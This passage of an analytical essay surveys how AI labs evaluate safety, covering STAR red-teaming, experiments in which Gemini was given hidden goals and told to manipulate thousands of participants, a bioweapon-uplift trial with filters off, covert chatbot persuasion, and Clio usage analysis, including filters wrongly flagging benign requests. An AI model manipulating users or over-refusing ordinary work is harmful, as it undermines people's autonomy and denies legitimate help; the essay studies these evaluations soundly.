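| Misbehaviour in simulated internal coding work | OpenAI | Capability | Real work shapes the test, but evaluators observe the model |
| Harmful manipulation | Google | Doubtful | Depends on whether evaluators measured changes in people or only scored messages |
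| Effect of AI on the pace of AI research | Google | Doubtful | Could be a capability forecast or a study of an organisation |

The mental health tests show why the rule needs to be strict. Their subject is close to the centre of the human interaction layer, and a simulated conversation may reveal failures that a single question would miss. But the tests have no human participants, so they cannot measure whether anyone's mental health improves or deteriorates.

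The section on AI research is one of the doubtful cases. According to its headings, AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end, and some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. The DeepMind framework counts a study of one hospital as systemic impact, so a study of one company's research could count too. Such a study would also resemble the Tavistock research in the mines. Google, however, files the assessment under loss of control, and its concern is a dangerous acceleration of AI development.

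Tests from different layers can also appear under one heading. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven companies by a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, lists ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus under dangerous capabilities. One is a trial of "uplift" in acquiring bioweapons, which belongs to the human interaction layer because uplift trials compare how far people get with and without a model's help. Two others involve experts trying to provoke dangerous outputs and could belong to either the capability or the human interaction layer. The remaining seven appear to be capability tests.

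One assessment, of the model's own welfare, doesn't fit well in any of the framework's layers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of an Anthropic system card, mentions a section on it. The sorting rule classes it as a capability evaluation because evaluators examine the model, but the layers were designed for harms to people, institutions and the environment.

On the strict reading, six of the eight headings in the table are wholly or mainly about capability. A generous reader could move the other two outwards, but the table would still have nothing on schools, employment or the news. OpenAI's newer *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a similar emphasis. The capabilities it tracks are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

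Both labs involve outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety lab, contributed tests to OpenAI's Astra card, and Google's report has sections on independent external testing for each of its three kinds of misuse. These outsiders mostly add more capability tests, which may make the results more trustworthy but do little to fill the gap that the DeepMind survey found.

The documents' purpose partly explains this. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the policy behind the Argon assessments, addresses severe risks from "high-impact capabilities", and Google presents it as a complement to its other safety practices. A report written to meet such a policy will be about capabilities. Google may study users or social effects elsewhere, as Anthropic does through its societal impacts team. Even so, labs have chosen to build their most prominent safety documents around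 capability thresholds, three years after DeepMind's researchers argued that capability tests alone cannot establish safety.

### What the counts miss

Nobody has said what the right proportion would be, so the figure of 85.6 percent is weaker evidence of neglect than it first appears. A carmaker might test thousands of components for every crash test and still have a sound safety programme. Weidinger and colleagues argue more carefully that the number of evaluations can't establish that an area is well covered, but that if there are none, nobody can currently evaluate that risk.

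The results also depend on the unit of counting. The DeepMind surveys give a year of hospital fieldwork the same weight as a benchmark that runs in an afternoon. In Google's Argon report, harmful manipulation is one of three misuse assessments but takes up about 15 of their 34 pages. If it belongs to the human interaction layer, that layer accounts for a third of the misuse assessments but nearly half the pages.

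The surveys also probably make the outer layers look better covered than they are, because they count an evaluation once, however often people use it. For example, Rauh and colleagues trace a 2019 test of sentiment bias that OpenAI modified for GPT-3. DeepMind then expanded the prompts for its Gopher model, and Google drew on those prompts for PaLM 2. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, whereas a field study of one hospital covers only that hospital. A count of evaluations carried out, rather than evaluations available, would probably tilt even further towards capability.

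The inclusion rule has the opposite effect. Both surveys required results from a generative AI system, so they left out research on social media or older software that evaluators could adapt. They also stopped in 2023, when many generative products had been in wide use for only a year or so. Studies of employment or public trust take longer than that, so some of the scarcity at the systemic impact layer was bound to occur, whatever researchers thought of context. Recruiting participants or following a workplace also takes far more time than running an automated test, which adds to the scarcity.

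Finally, a count of publications misses work that a lab does not publish. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its latest model, without a model card, despite its public promises on transparency. A spokesperson said that Google had evaluated the model before release and that a report was coming. A count based on model cards that week would have missed any such evaluations. By July, Google had published an account of the model's chemical and biological tests that the Future of Life Institute considered moderately detailed and that included quantitative results.

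## Experiments with human participants

Few of the evaluations that labs publish observe people, but since proposing its framework, Google DeepMind has run several large evaluations that do. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) say in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* that the company added such studies to its benchmarks and red teaming partly to learn whether users believe a model's false statements.

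### How STAR assigned its testers and raters

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to put the sociotechnical idea into practice with *STAR*, a red-teaming exercise meant to fix two weaknesses in ordinary red teaming. Testers who choose their own attacks tend to return to the same easy ones, and merging raters' labels can erase a minority's view, a risk described in the 2023 framework.

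In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations in English with a proprietary language model. A program generated each tester's instructions from a template with up to five parameters: a safety rule to get the model to break, how hard to push the model, a kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice and, for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. The researchers defined these groups by race, gender or both.

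The researchers then matched raters to the subject of each conversation. Medical professionals rated conversations about medicine, fact-checkers rated those about public affairs, and members of the targeted group rated those about hate speech and stereotypes. Testers who belonged to a group also made half of the attacks on it, so that the researchers could compare them with other testers.

Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from the model definitely breaking the rule to definitely not breaking it, and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a rating with reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings. They found that the third raters mostly weighed the arguments as a judge would and seldom just took a side.

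To test whether matching raters to the targeted group mattered, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues also had some people rate conversations about groups they did not belong to. Members of the targeted group judged that the model broke the rule in 45 percent of cases. The figure for non-members is 39 percent in the paper's table but 30 percent in its text. The 39 percent figure fits better with the separate results for each rule. On hate speech, members saw a violation in 50 percent of their ratings and non-members in 41 percent. On stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

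The written reasons help explain the gap. Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while non-members more often objected when the model let a user's prejudiced remark pass. Matching the testers, as opposed to the raters, did not significantly affect how often attacks succeeded.

STAR is still mostly a capability test, because raters judged the model's outputs and nobody measured how the conversations affected users. Its sociotechnical part is the careful choice of whose judgements count towards the score. A lab hides this choice, which STAR makes visible, when it reports a single hate-speech rate from an unspecified pool of raters.

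### Identity as knowledge or as a parameter

Feminist scholars in science studies use the term "situated knowledge" for the idea that what people can know depends partly on their social position. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues come close to this idea when they count lived experience as expertise, alongside medical training. The nine-point gap on hate speech supports them, since raters chosen without regard to identity would have missed some of what group members noticed.

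However, STAR turns a person's social position into a value in a template. The instructions covered only race and gender, partly because more complicated combinations would have overloaded the testers. The researchers could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they wanted. A rater has to stand in for everyone with the same label, although two women of the same race may disagree about what insults them.

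Some simplification of this kind is hard to avoid, because finding the gap between members and non-members required sorting people into groups. The categories also revealed that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than about white men, which separate tests on race and gender would have missed.

The more serious limit is that the rules came from a proprietary safety policy, so raters could judge whether the model had broken a rule, but not whether the rule was a good one. STAR's participants had a much narrower role than those in STELA, a DeepMind project that drew up rules from focus groups with marginalised people and involved four of the same researchers.

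Even so, the raters' explanations went beyond that job and into what the rule should mean. They argued about whether a fictional story "promotes" the stereotypes in it, and whether to blame the model when a tester had tricked it. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues write that DeepMind can update its safety policy when an evaluation exposes an ambiguity, so the raters' reasons could have led to changes in the rules, but only if the company chose to make them. STAR used situated knowledge to apply a definition of harm that DeepMind wrote.

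The researchers' instructions also determined what STAR could find. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues compared its conversations with ones that users had flagged as bad. The STAR conversations were mainly about gender, race and medicine, as the instructions intended. Users had mostly flagged conversations about advice, recommendations and code, or ones in which the model refused to help. Two earlier red-teaming collections, from Anthropic and the hacker conference DEF CON, did not fully match the users' complaints either.

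### The manipulation experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants: 3,590 in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. The team, which included Laura Weidinger, tested Gemini 3 Pro, and the paper explains the methods behind the manipulation results in that model's card. Unlike STAR, these experiments clearly belong to the human interaction layer.

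Akbulut and colleagues separate manipulation from rational persuasion, in which one person offers another facts and reasons to examine. A manipulator instead gets around the other person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The researchers regard manipulation as a harm in itself, even when it fails, so they measured both how often the model used manipulative techniques and how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

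Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read a set of flip cards, and the rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. The cards and the model all favoured one side. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every chat. For half of the chatting participants, they told it to pursue that goal using specific manipulative techniques. For the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or make up information. Participants then gave their view again and decided whether to act on it.

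The task depended on the setting. In the public policy experiments, participants considered questions such as whether the British government should invest in high-speed rail. They could then agree to sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could stake real bonus money on their choice. In health, they chose between two food supplements, one more effective but with a higher risk of side effects, and could exchange some of their bonus for a trial. They could also ask to consult a financial or health adviser. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

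The table compares the people who chatted with those who read the cards. An odds ratio of 1 means chatting and reading had the same effect, and a higher ratio means chatting had a larger effect. In each cell, the first figure is for the model instructed to manipulate and the second is for the model given only a hidden goal. A dagger marks ratios that are statistically distinguishable from 1.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
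|---|---|---|---|
| Held their original view more strongly | 1.46† / 1.39† | 4.76† / 3.53† | 1.04 / 0.73† |
| Switched sides | 2.10† / 1.83† | 3.44† / 3.05† | 1.42† / 0.79 |
| Agreed to a petition or a consultation | 1.34† / 1.25† | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52† / 1.38† | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was highly effective in finance, less so in public policy and least effective in health. Their counts cast doubt on part of this conclusion. The flip cards strengthened the views of only 17 percent of the participants who could have shown that effect in finance, compared with 58 percent in health. The manipulative model did so for 49 percent in finance and 59 percent in health. The very large odds ratio in finance is therefore largely due to the weakness of the cards. The researchers acknowledge that their health cards, which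 looked like reviews from a focus group, may have been unusually convincing.

The difference between finance and health is more robust when measured by how many people switched sides. Among participants who started out opposed, the manipulative model persuaded 65 percent in finance and the cards 35 percent, compared with 55 and 46 percent in health. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful in health, perhaps because its safeguards on medical subjects made it stick closely to its instructions.

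Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to act on them. A company that measured only changes in Americans' beliefs would have learned little about what the same model might lead people in India to do.

### Whether it was the manipulation that worked

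The model used manipulative techniques in 30.3 percent of its responses when instructed to, and in 8.8 percent when given only a hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues counted these techniques only in the public policy experiments, where the extra manipulation made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Across all three settings, the two versions of the model differed significantly on only three of twelve outcomes.

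People were also less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people and institutions around them. These correlations do not establish that appeals to guilt backfired. But they suggest that a benchmark that counted manipulative phrases would be a poor guide to a model's effect on people, which is a good argument for having a human interaction layer.

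The same results make it hard to say how much harm the manipulation itself did. The flip cards were one-sided but could not answer questions or respond to objections, and no group talked to an open and even-handed chatbot. Any lively conversation may have produced much of the same effect when compared with reading cards. Akbulut and colleagues use the term "persuasive efficacy" for this reason.

Outside experts in fields such as psychology and political science helped to choose eight techniques to count as manipulation, and a language model then searched the conversations for them. The model agreed with expert raters about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but with other human raters only 57 percent of the time on difficult ones.

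In a further small test, agreement between experts and laypeople was no better than chance. The experts' agreement with the language model was slightly higher but still very weak, and Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had captured a more stable idea of manipulation. STAR had treated disagreement between raters as information, but here the laypeople's judgement counted for less, even though they are the people a chatbot would be manipulating. Perhaps they miss techniques that experts recognise, or do not mind some of what experts call manipulation. Asking them for their reasons, as STAR did, would have helped to tell which.

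### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent trial that provides a more demanding check on whether a capability score predicts what people can do. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represent the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

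Models of that period already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks. Yet only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is well within what chance could produce.

The trial leaves open the possibility that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. With so few successes, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group also took less time. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an analysis of all five tasks together, the most likely effect of AI was a success rate about 1.4 times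 as high, with a range from some harm to a 2.6-fold improvement.

AI had helped novices much more on tasks they could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The people and the tasks were different, so the laboratory setting may not explain the whole difference in results. But Hong and colleagues give good reasons why a laboratory would be harder. A beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Keeping cells free of contamination is also partly a manual skill, which is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

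Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The participants who used AI most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

This strongly supports the constructivist view of capability. How much a model helps someone make a virus depends on that person's training and equipment, and on whether a good video is available. But it can also change with the model. The models in the trial were well behind those available by late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

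### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Participants in the manipulation experiments had to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen, for at least five exchanges, with a model that was trying to influence them. The laboratory trial mostly avoids this weakness. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when the subject has to come up on its own.

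Researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second used the ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users listen to a political argument.

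Other researchers had already shown that AI is persuasive when people stay for the whole conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants discussed British policies with either an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the AI moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli thinks such results have not carried over to the real world, and Simon (2026) also argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that influence may be harder to achieve outside a study.

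Secrecy alone does not explain why covert persuasion had so little effect, because DeepMind's model also had a hidden goal and changed many people's minds. A more likely explanation is that DeepMind's participants spent a whole conversation on the subject, whereas people using a chatbot for their own purposes may seldom mention economic policy. If so, a covert chatbot could still have a large effect on the few who discuss politics with it every day. A shift of one point across a whole electorate could also decide a close vote.

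Pinch's question about whether a test resembles actual use applies to the human interaction layer as much as to a benchmark, because adding people to a test doesn't make it realistic if the researchers decide what those people will talk about. DeepMind's finance experiments may be closer to real use than its policy ones, since someone who asks a chatbot where to put their savings has chosen the topic themselves.

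### Who decides what to measure

All of these researchers fixed their main outcomes in advance. Velez et al. and Hong et al. also registered their plans publicly, so that they could not search the data afterwards for a favourable result. Committing in advance makes a randomised experiment trustworthy, but it also prevents participants from changing the question once they know what the experience is like.

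In practice, researchers sometimes change the outcome measure during or after a trial. On the second day, Hong and colleagues added an easier standard for measuring liquids because so few people were passing, and let those who met it move on. After the trial, but before they knew who had used AI, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original level, because the materials they had supplied made the higher target unrealistic. Both changes were reasonable, and they support Pinch and Bijker's point that people have to decide what counts as "working".

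Participants had no role in designing this trial. Its funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, which also had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Leaving participants out of the design matters little here, because they were novices standing in for would-be attackers, whose opinion of what counts as harm is irrelevant. The people with a claim to be consulted would be those an outbreak might kill.

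In the manipulation experiments, however, the participants were the people whom the model might harm. Akbulut and colleagues say that a change of belief or behaviour is a harmful outcome only if it goes against the person's own interests, but they measured only whether people changed. Their measure would not distinguish someone who was glad to have been persuaded to support high-speed rail from someone who felt cheated after giving up a bonus for a supplement. At the end, the researchers revealed the deception in a video and quizzed participants to check that they had understood it. They could also have asked whether participants felt manipulated, but they had collected all the survey answers before the video.

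## Observation of deployed systems and their effects on society

Researchers choose what people discuss with a chatbot in an experiment, but AI companies also hold enormous records of ordinary use, where people choose for themselves. Since late 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have both published large studies based on such records. These studies are the best answer so far to the complaint that labs ignore how people actually use their products. It is less clear that they measure systemic impact, because data from even a million conversations may not show what happened in the offices and schools where people had them.

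### How Clio sorts conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool of the same name that Anthropic built to study conversations without having staff read them. An analyst starts with a sample of conversations and a question, such as what task the user wants done. Claude reads each conversation and writes a short answer. Software then turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm uses these numbers to sort the conversations into clusters. Claude looks at examples from each cluster and writes a title and summary for the cluster. Finally, the tool groups the clusters, which may number in the thousands, under broader headings.

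Clio protects privacy in four ways. Claude is instructed to omit private details from its answers, and later from the cluster summaries. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations. A model then reads the summaries and removes clusters that still contain private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the clusters that remained. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information despite these protections.

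To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated almost 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94 percent to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, far less than sending a researcher to observe an office for a week.

Anthropic also uses Clio to enforce its rules. In these runs it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In one run, Anthropic found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke a rule or showed that the accounts were working together, but the pattern across conversations led to further investigation, which showed that they were. Anthropic then removed the accounts.

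Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's automatic safety filters, which had flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The filters caught only 31 percent of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. A benchmark would have found these errors only if somebody had thought to include such conversations.

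Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio can't show what people do after a conversation, so it can't directly observe the full effects on society. It also misses rare events, however serious, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. They recommend combining it with surveys, qualitative research and studies of real-world impact.

### What the Economic Index counts

Anthropic used Clio to build its Economic Index, a series of reports on AI and work. The first, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025), matched more than four million conversations to the tasks that make up American occupations. Software development and writing accounted for nearly half of all use. About 57 percent of use looked like augmentation, where a person works on a task with Claude's help, and 43 percent looked like automation, where the person hands the task to Claude.

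In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations hour by hour. Personal use rose from around 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under half at weekends. Requests for recipes peaked at 6 p.m. and requests for sleep advice at about 5 a.m. On the day before the American tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

These findings mostly show how society affects the use of Claude, whereas the systemic impact layer concerns how Claude affects society. A surge of tax questions does not show whether people filed correct returns or whether accountants lost clients. Some of the results on delegation come closer to showing such effects. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, needed a single human prompt. That is a large change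 in how people work with Claude, but it does not show what happened to the writers whom a company might otherwise have hired.

Anthropic concedes that "usage data only carries so much information" and that seeing Claude's effect on the economy will also require employment and productivity figures. It therefore added a survey and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions. Ten percent thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 percent.

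Survey respondents who delegated most to Claude were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security, but Anthropic can't rule out that enthusiasts delegate more. The survey reached only Claude users and left out infrequent ones, and women made up just 12 percent of its linked sample. For studying systemic impact, its most important omission is people who never use Claude but have less work because a colleague does.

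### What OpenAI learned about ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers use of the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it. Automated classifiers sorted the messages, and no researcher read them. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent of the total to more than 70 percent. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together made up nearly 80 percent of conversations.

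OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* uses a sample of 1.5 million conversations and classifies messages as asking (49 percent), doing (40 percent) or expressing (11 percent). These categories do not correspond to Anthropic's division into augmentation and automation. For example, OpenAI's scheme counts a request for legal advice as "asking", which sounds harmless to employment, even when the chatbot replaces a paid lawyer.

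The study does describe a whole population in one respect, the spread of adoption. Among users whose first names suggested a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37 to 52 percent between January 2024 and July 2025. Adoption also grew more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. OpenAI says this spread supports its belief that access to AI should be a basic right. Kou, Calacci and Lin's *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) calls statements about the social benefits of machine learning "social claims" and argues that researchers should have to defend them. Widespread use is good evidence that people find ChatGPT helpful, but weak evidence about whether access should be a right or whether people were better off for following its advice.

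OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 and ranks countries by messages per person. It leaves out organisations' accounts and the coding tool Codex, so OpenAI warns that the data probably understate business and technical use. The company publishes separate data on organisations.

Averages can also hide a small group of people for whom a chatbot matters a lot. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies on emotional use. In the first, OpenAI used software to search more than three million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. In the second, 981 people took part in a four-week trial. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

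A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. In the trial, people who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and dependence, and less contact with other people. Voice seemed to help with loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

The trial can't establish that heavy use made people lonely, because the researchers randomised the voice and the kind of conversation but let people decide how long to talk. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Every participant also used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison with people who didn't use it. Pairing the studies was still a good idea, because the usage data indicated how common emotional conversations were outside a study, while the trial could test the effect of a design choice such as voice. Both studies belong to the human interaction layer, since neither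 followed users' friends and families.

### One office, seen through its logs

Suppose an insurance company gives its claims department a chatbot. An analyst could learn from the conversation logs that staff mostly use it to draft letters, how many revisions they ask for, and whether they are starting to hand over whole cases. This is worth knowing, and might well be more accurate than the department head's impression.

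The analyst could still misidentify who was using the chatbot. The Economic Index classifies each conversation by the occupation whose workers normally do the task. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents to Anthropic's survey, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions, probably because managers also use Claude for other kinds of work. If a claims manager used the chatbot to write a letter, this method would classify the conversation as clerical work. The important change might be that a clerk no longer writes the letter.

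How often people use a system for a task is also a poor guide to how important the task is. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of more than 200,000 sessions involving research. Data analysis accounted for about a third of Claude sessions, but the scientists whom Anthropic surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

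An interviewer in the claims department could ask who chose the chatbot, whether staff had a say, and what they had stopped doing since it arrived. Some answers would be incomplete, because people don't always notice how their work has changed or want to tell a stranger. A researcher who spent a few months in the office might discover that one clerk, who wouldn't appear in the chatbot's logs, never opened it and spent the afternoons correcting everyone else's letters. Researchers learned about the nurses' part in Duke University Hospital's sepsis program in much the same way.

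Anthropic has published something closer to a workplace study of its own staff. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Output per person rose, for instance in code and contracts processed. But reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half the working week, so people began building tools to monitor the agents instead. The company also hired a smaller share of junior technical staff, and managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement when hiring.

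Under the DeepMind framework, a study of one organisation counts as an evaluation of systemic impact. Researchers would not have found the change in hiring from conversation logs alone. Junior hiring fell as the use of agents grew, but this does not prove that the agents caused the fall. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may be an early sign of what other companies will experience, but few of them have a workforce that builds the technology. Anthropic's employees may also be less frank about their employer's product than about another company's.

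In December 2025 Anthropic also used an AI interviewer to ask users about their hopes and fears. Nearly 81,000 people took part, and Anthropic calls it the largest qualitative study of its kind. Participants could raise concerns in their own words, which people are not asked to do when their usage is logged. But the study did not include observation of people at work, and people who had never used the chatbot would not have been invited.

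People in an office also differ in how much of the data they can see. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) introduces reports that show a client organisation what work people are doing with Claude, and where. In the insurance company, such reports would let the managers who had bought the chatbot see more of how it was used, which would give a fieldworker more reason to write down what the clerks thought of it.

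### Who may ask the questions

Outsiders can't collect this evidence themselves, and public collections of chatbot conversations lean towards casual use. By publishing their data, the labs have given economists and policymakers information they would not otherwise have, but the labs also choose the categories. In January, for example, Anthropic (2026) introduced "economic primitives", such as how complex a task is and whether Claude succeeded at it, which it measures by having Claude answer fixed questions about each conversation. A trade union might have asked whether the user's employer required them to use Claude.

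Researchers have mostly gained access by invitation. The economist David Deming, a co-author of the ChatGPT study, was presenting other research at OpenAI when the company's chief economist suggested working together on its internal data, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Some of the analysis took place in a "data clean room". UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* explains that researchers there could run only pre-approved queries and see results only for groups of at least 100 users.

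A company that owns the data may also choose not to publish unwelcome findings. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a Wired report in which four unnamed people said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative effects. They linked this reluctance to the departures of at least two researchers, including Tom Cunningham, another co-author of the ChatGPT study. OpenAI said it had only broadened the team's scope. The dispute raises the question of what research OpenAI may have left unpublished, though it doesn't cast doubt on the numbers in the ChatGPT study.

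Anthropic has gone furthest towards letting outside researchers study how people use its models. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies. Each team used Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, on about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. Early results from METR indicated that newer models saved users more time.

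The contracts left the researchers free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The company could review their work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude. It also released the same data to the public and had a team at Imperial College London try, without success, to identify users from it.

Anthropic still kept a good deal of control. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says the company chose groups it already knew and trusted, and its own Societal Impacts team made the final decision about what data to share. Anthropic redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the clusters it reviewed for each team, mostly to avoid publicising ways round its safeguards. It also withheld one set of results from the Oxford team because it suspected a badly worded question had made them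 misleading.

That may have been the right decision, but the Oxford researchers could not check it by reading the conversations. They depended on Claude's reading of them, and Anthropic warns that Claude tends to overstate problems. If a question asks for a fault in every conversation, Claude will find one, and a cluster's description can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". The 2024 accuracy tests covered conversation topics but not judgements about users' emotions or Claude's behaviour, which the Oxford team studied. METR was better placed, because it could compare Claude's estimates of how long tasks took with times recorded in an earlier study.

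Privacy justifies some of these restrictions, since few users would want a visiting academic to read their conversations about a divorce or an illness. But protecting users does not require the company to choose which researchers get access or to make the final decision about what they receive. An independent body could do both under the same privacy rules. The pilot gave three teams real freedom over their questions and conclusions, which is more than the public signs of participation that Selznick called formal co-optation. But it did not give anyone a right to ask further questions, and it excluded business accounts, so none of the three teams could have studied the insurance office.

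## Accounts from inside organisations and cases of release decisions

Anthropic had no obligation to act on what the three outside teams learned about Claude. Most published evaluations report the result but not who received it or whether it changed a release. To find that out, outsiders have to rely on company statements and on current and former employees, and nearly all of these sources have an interest in how the events are portrayed.

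### Who received the results at DeepMind

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger et al., 2024) describes how Google DeepMind evaluated its first Gemini models, especially Gemini Ultra. To find risks, interdisciplinary teams tried to anticipate harms, and staff monitored incidents involving AI systems already in use. Internal priorities and public promises, such as voluntary commitments to the White House, helped determine which risks took priority. Earlier releases had suggested that people would ask about medicine, employment and current affairs, so evaluators paid particular attention to those subjects.

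DeepMind wrote rules for Gemini Ultra on matters such as child safety, hate speech and factual accuracy. Developers could regularly run "development evaluations" to see whether the model was improving. Separate "assurance evaluations", run before the decision on public release, used prompts that the developers could not see. This followed the 2023 framework's advice to keep some tests secret from developers.

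The Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior DeepMind experts, met before the first Gemini release to learn how to interpret the assurance results. DeepMind also invited independent organisations to test the model. After internal reviews of early models that handled images and video revealed a need for better tests of bias, DeepMind's researchers adopted some existing tests and developed new ones. But Weidinger and colleagues give no example of a result that delayed or altered a release, and they do not explain whether the council could stop one.

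The safety teams mainly used static benchmarks that a program could score, such as multiple-choice questions about bias. They also used programs to imitate human raters, because people could not keep up with the demand for evaluations. Weidinger and colleagues nevertheless end by urging the field to measure "what matters, not what is easy to measure".

DeepMind now studies people more than it did then and publishes more about its tests. By 2026 it had run manipulation experiments with more than 10,000 people and was publishing long safety reports with sections on external testing. However, outsiders cannot tell from these changes who can refuse a release.

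### What engineers count as evidence

A review panel can act only on concerns that reach it, and colleagues may dismiss a concern raised in the wrong form. Widder explored this in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) through 75 interviews with technologists between early 2021 and late 2023. Most worked in companies, from start-ups to multinationals, and the others were academics, activists or open-source contributors.

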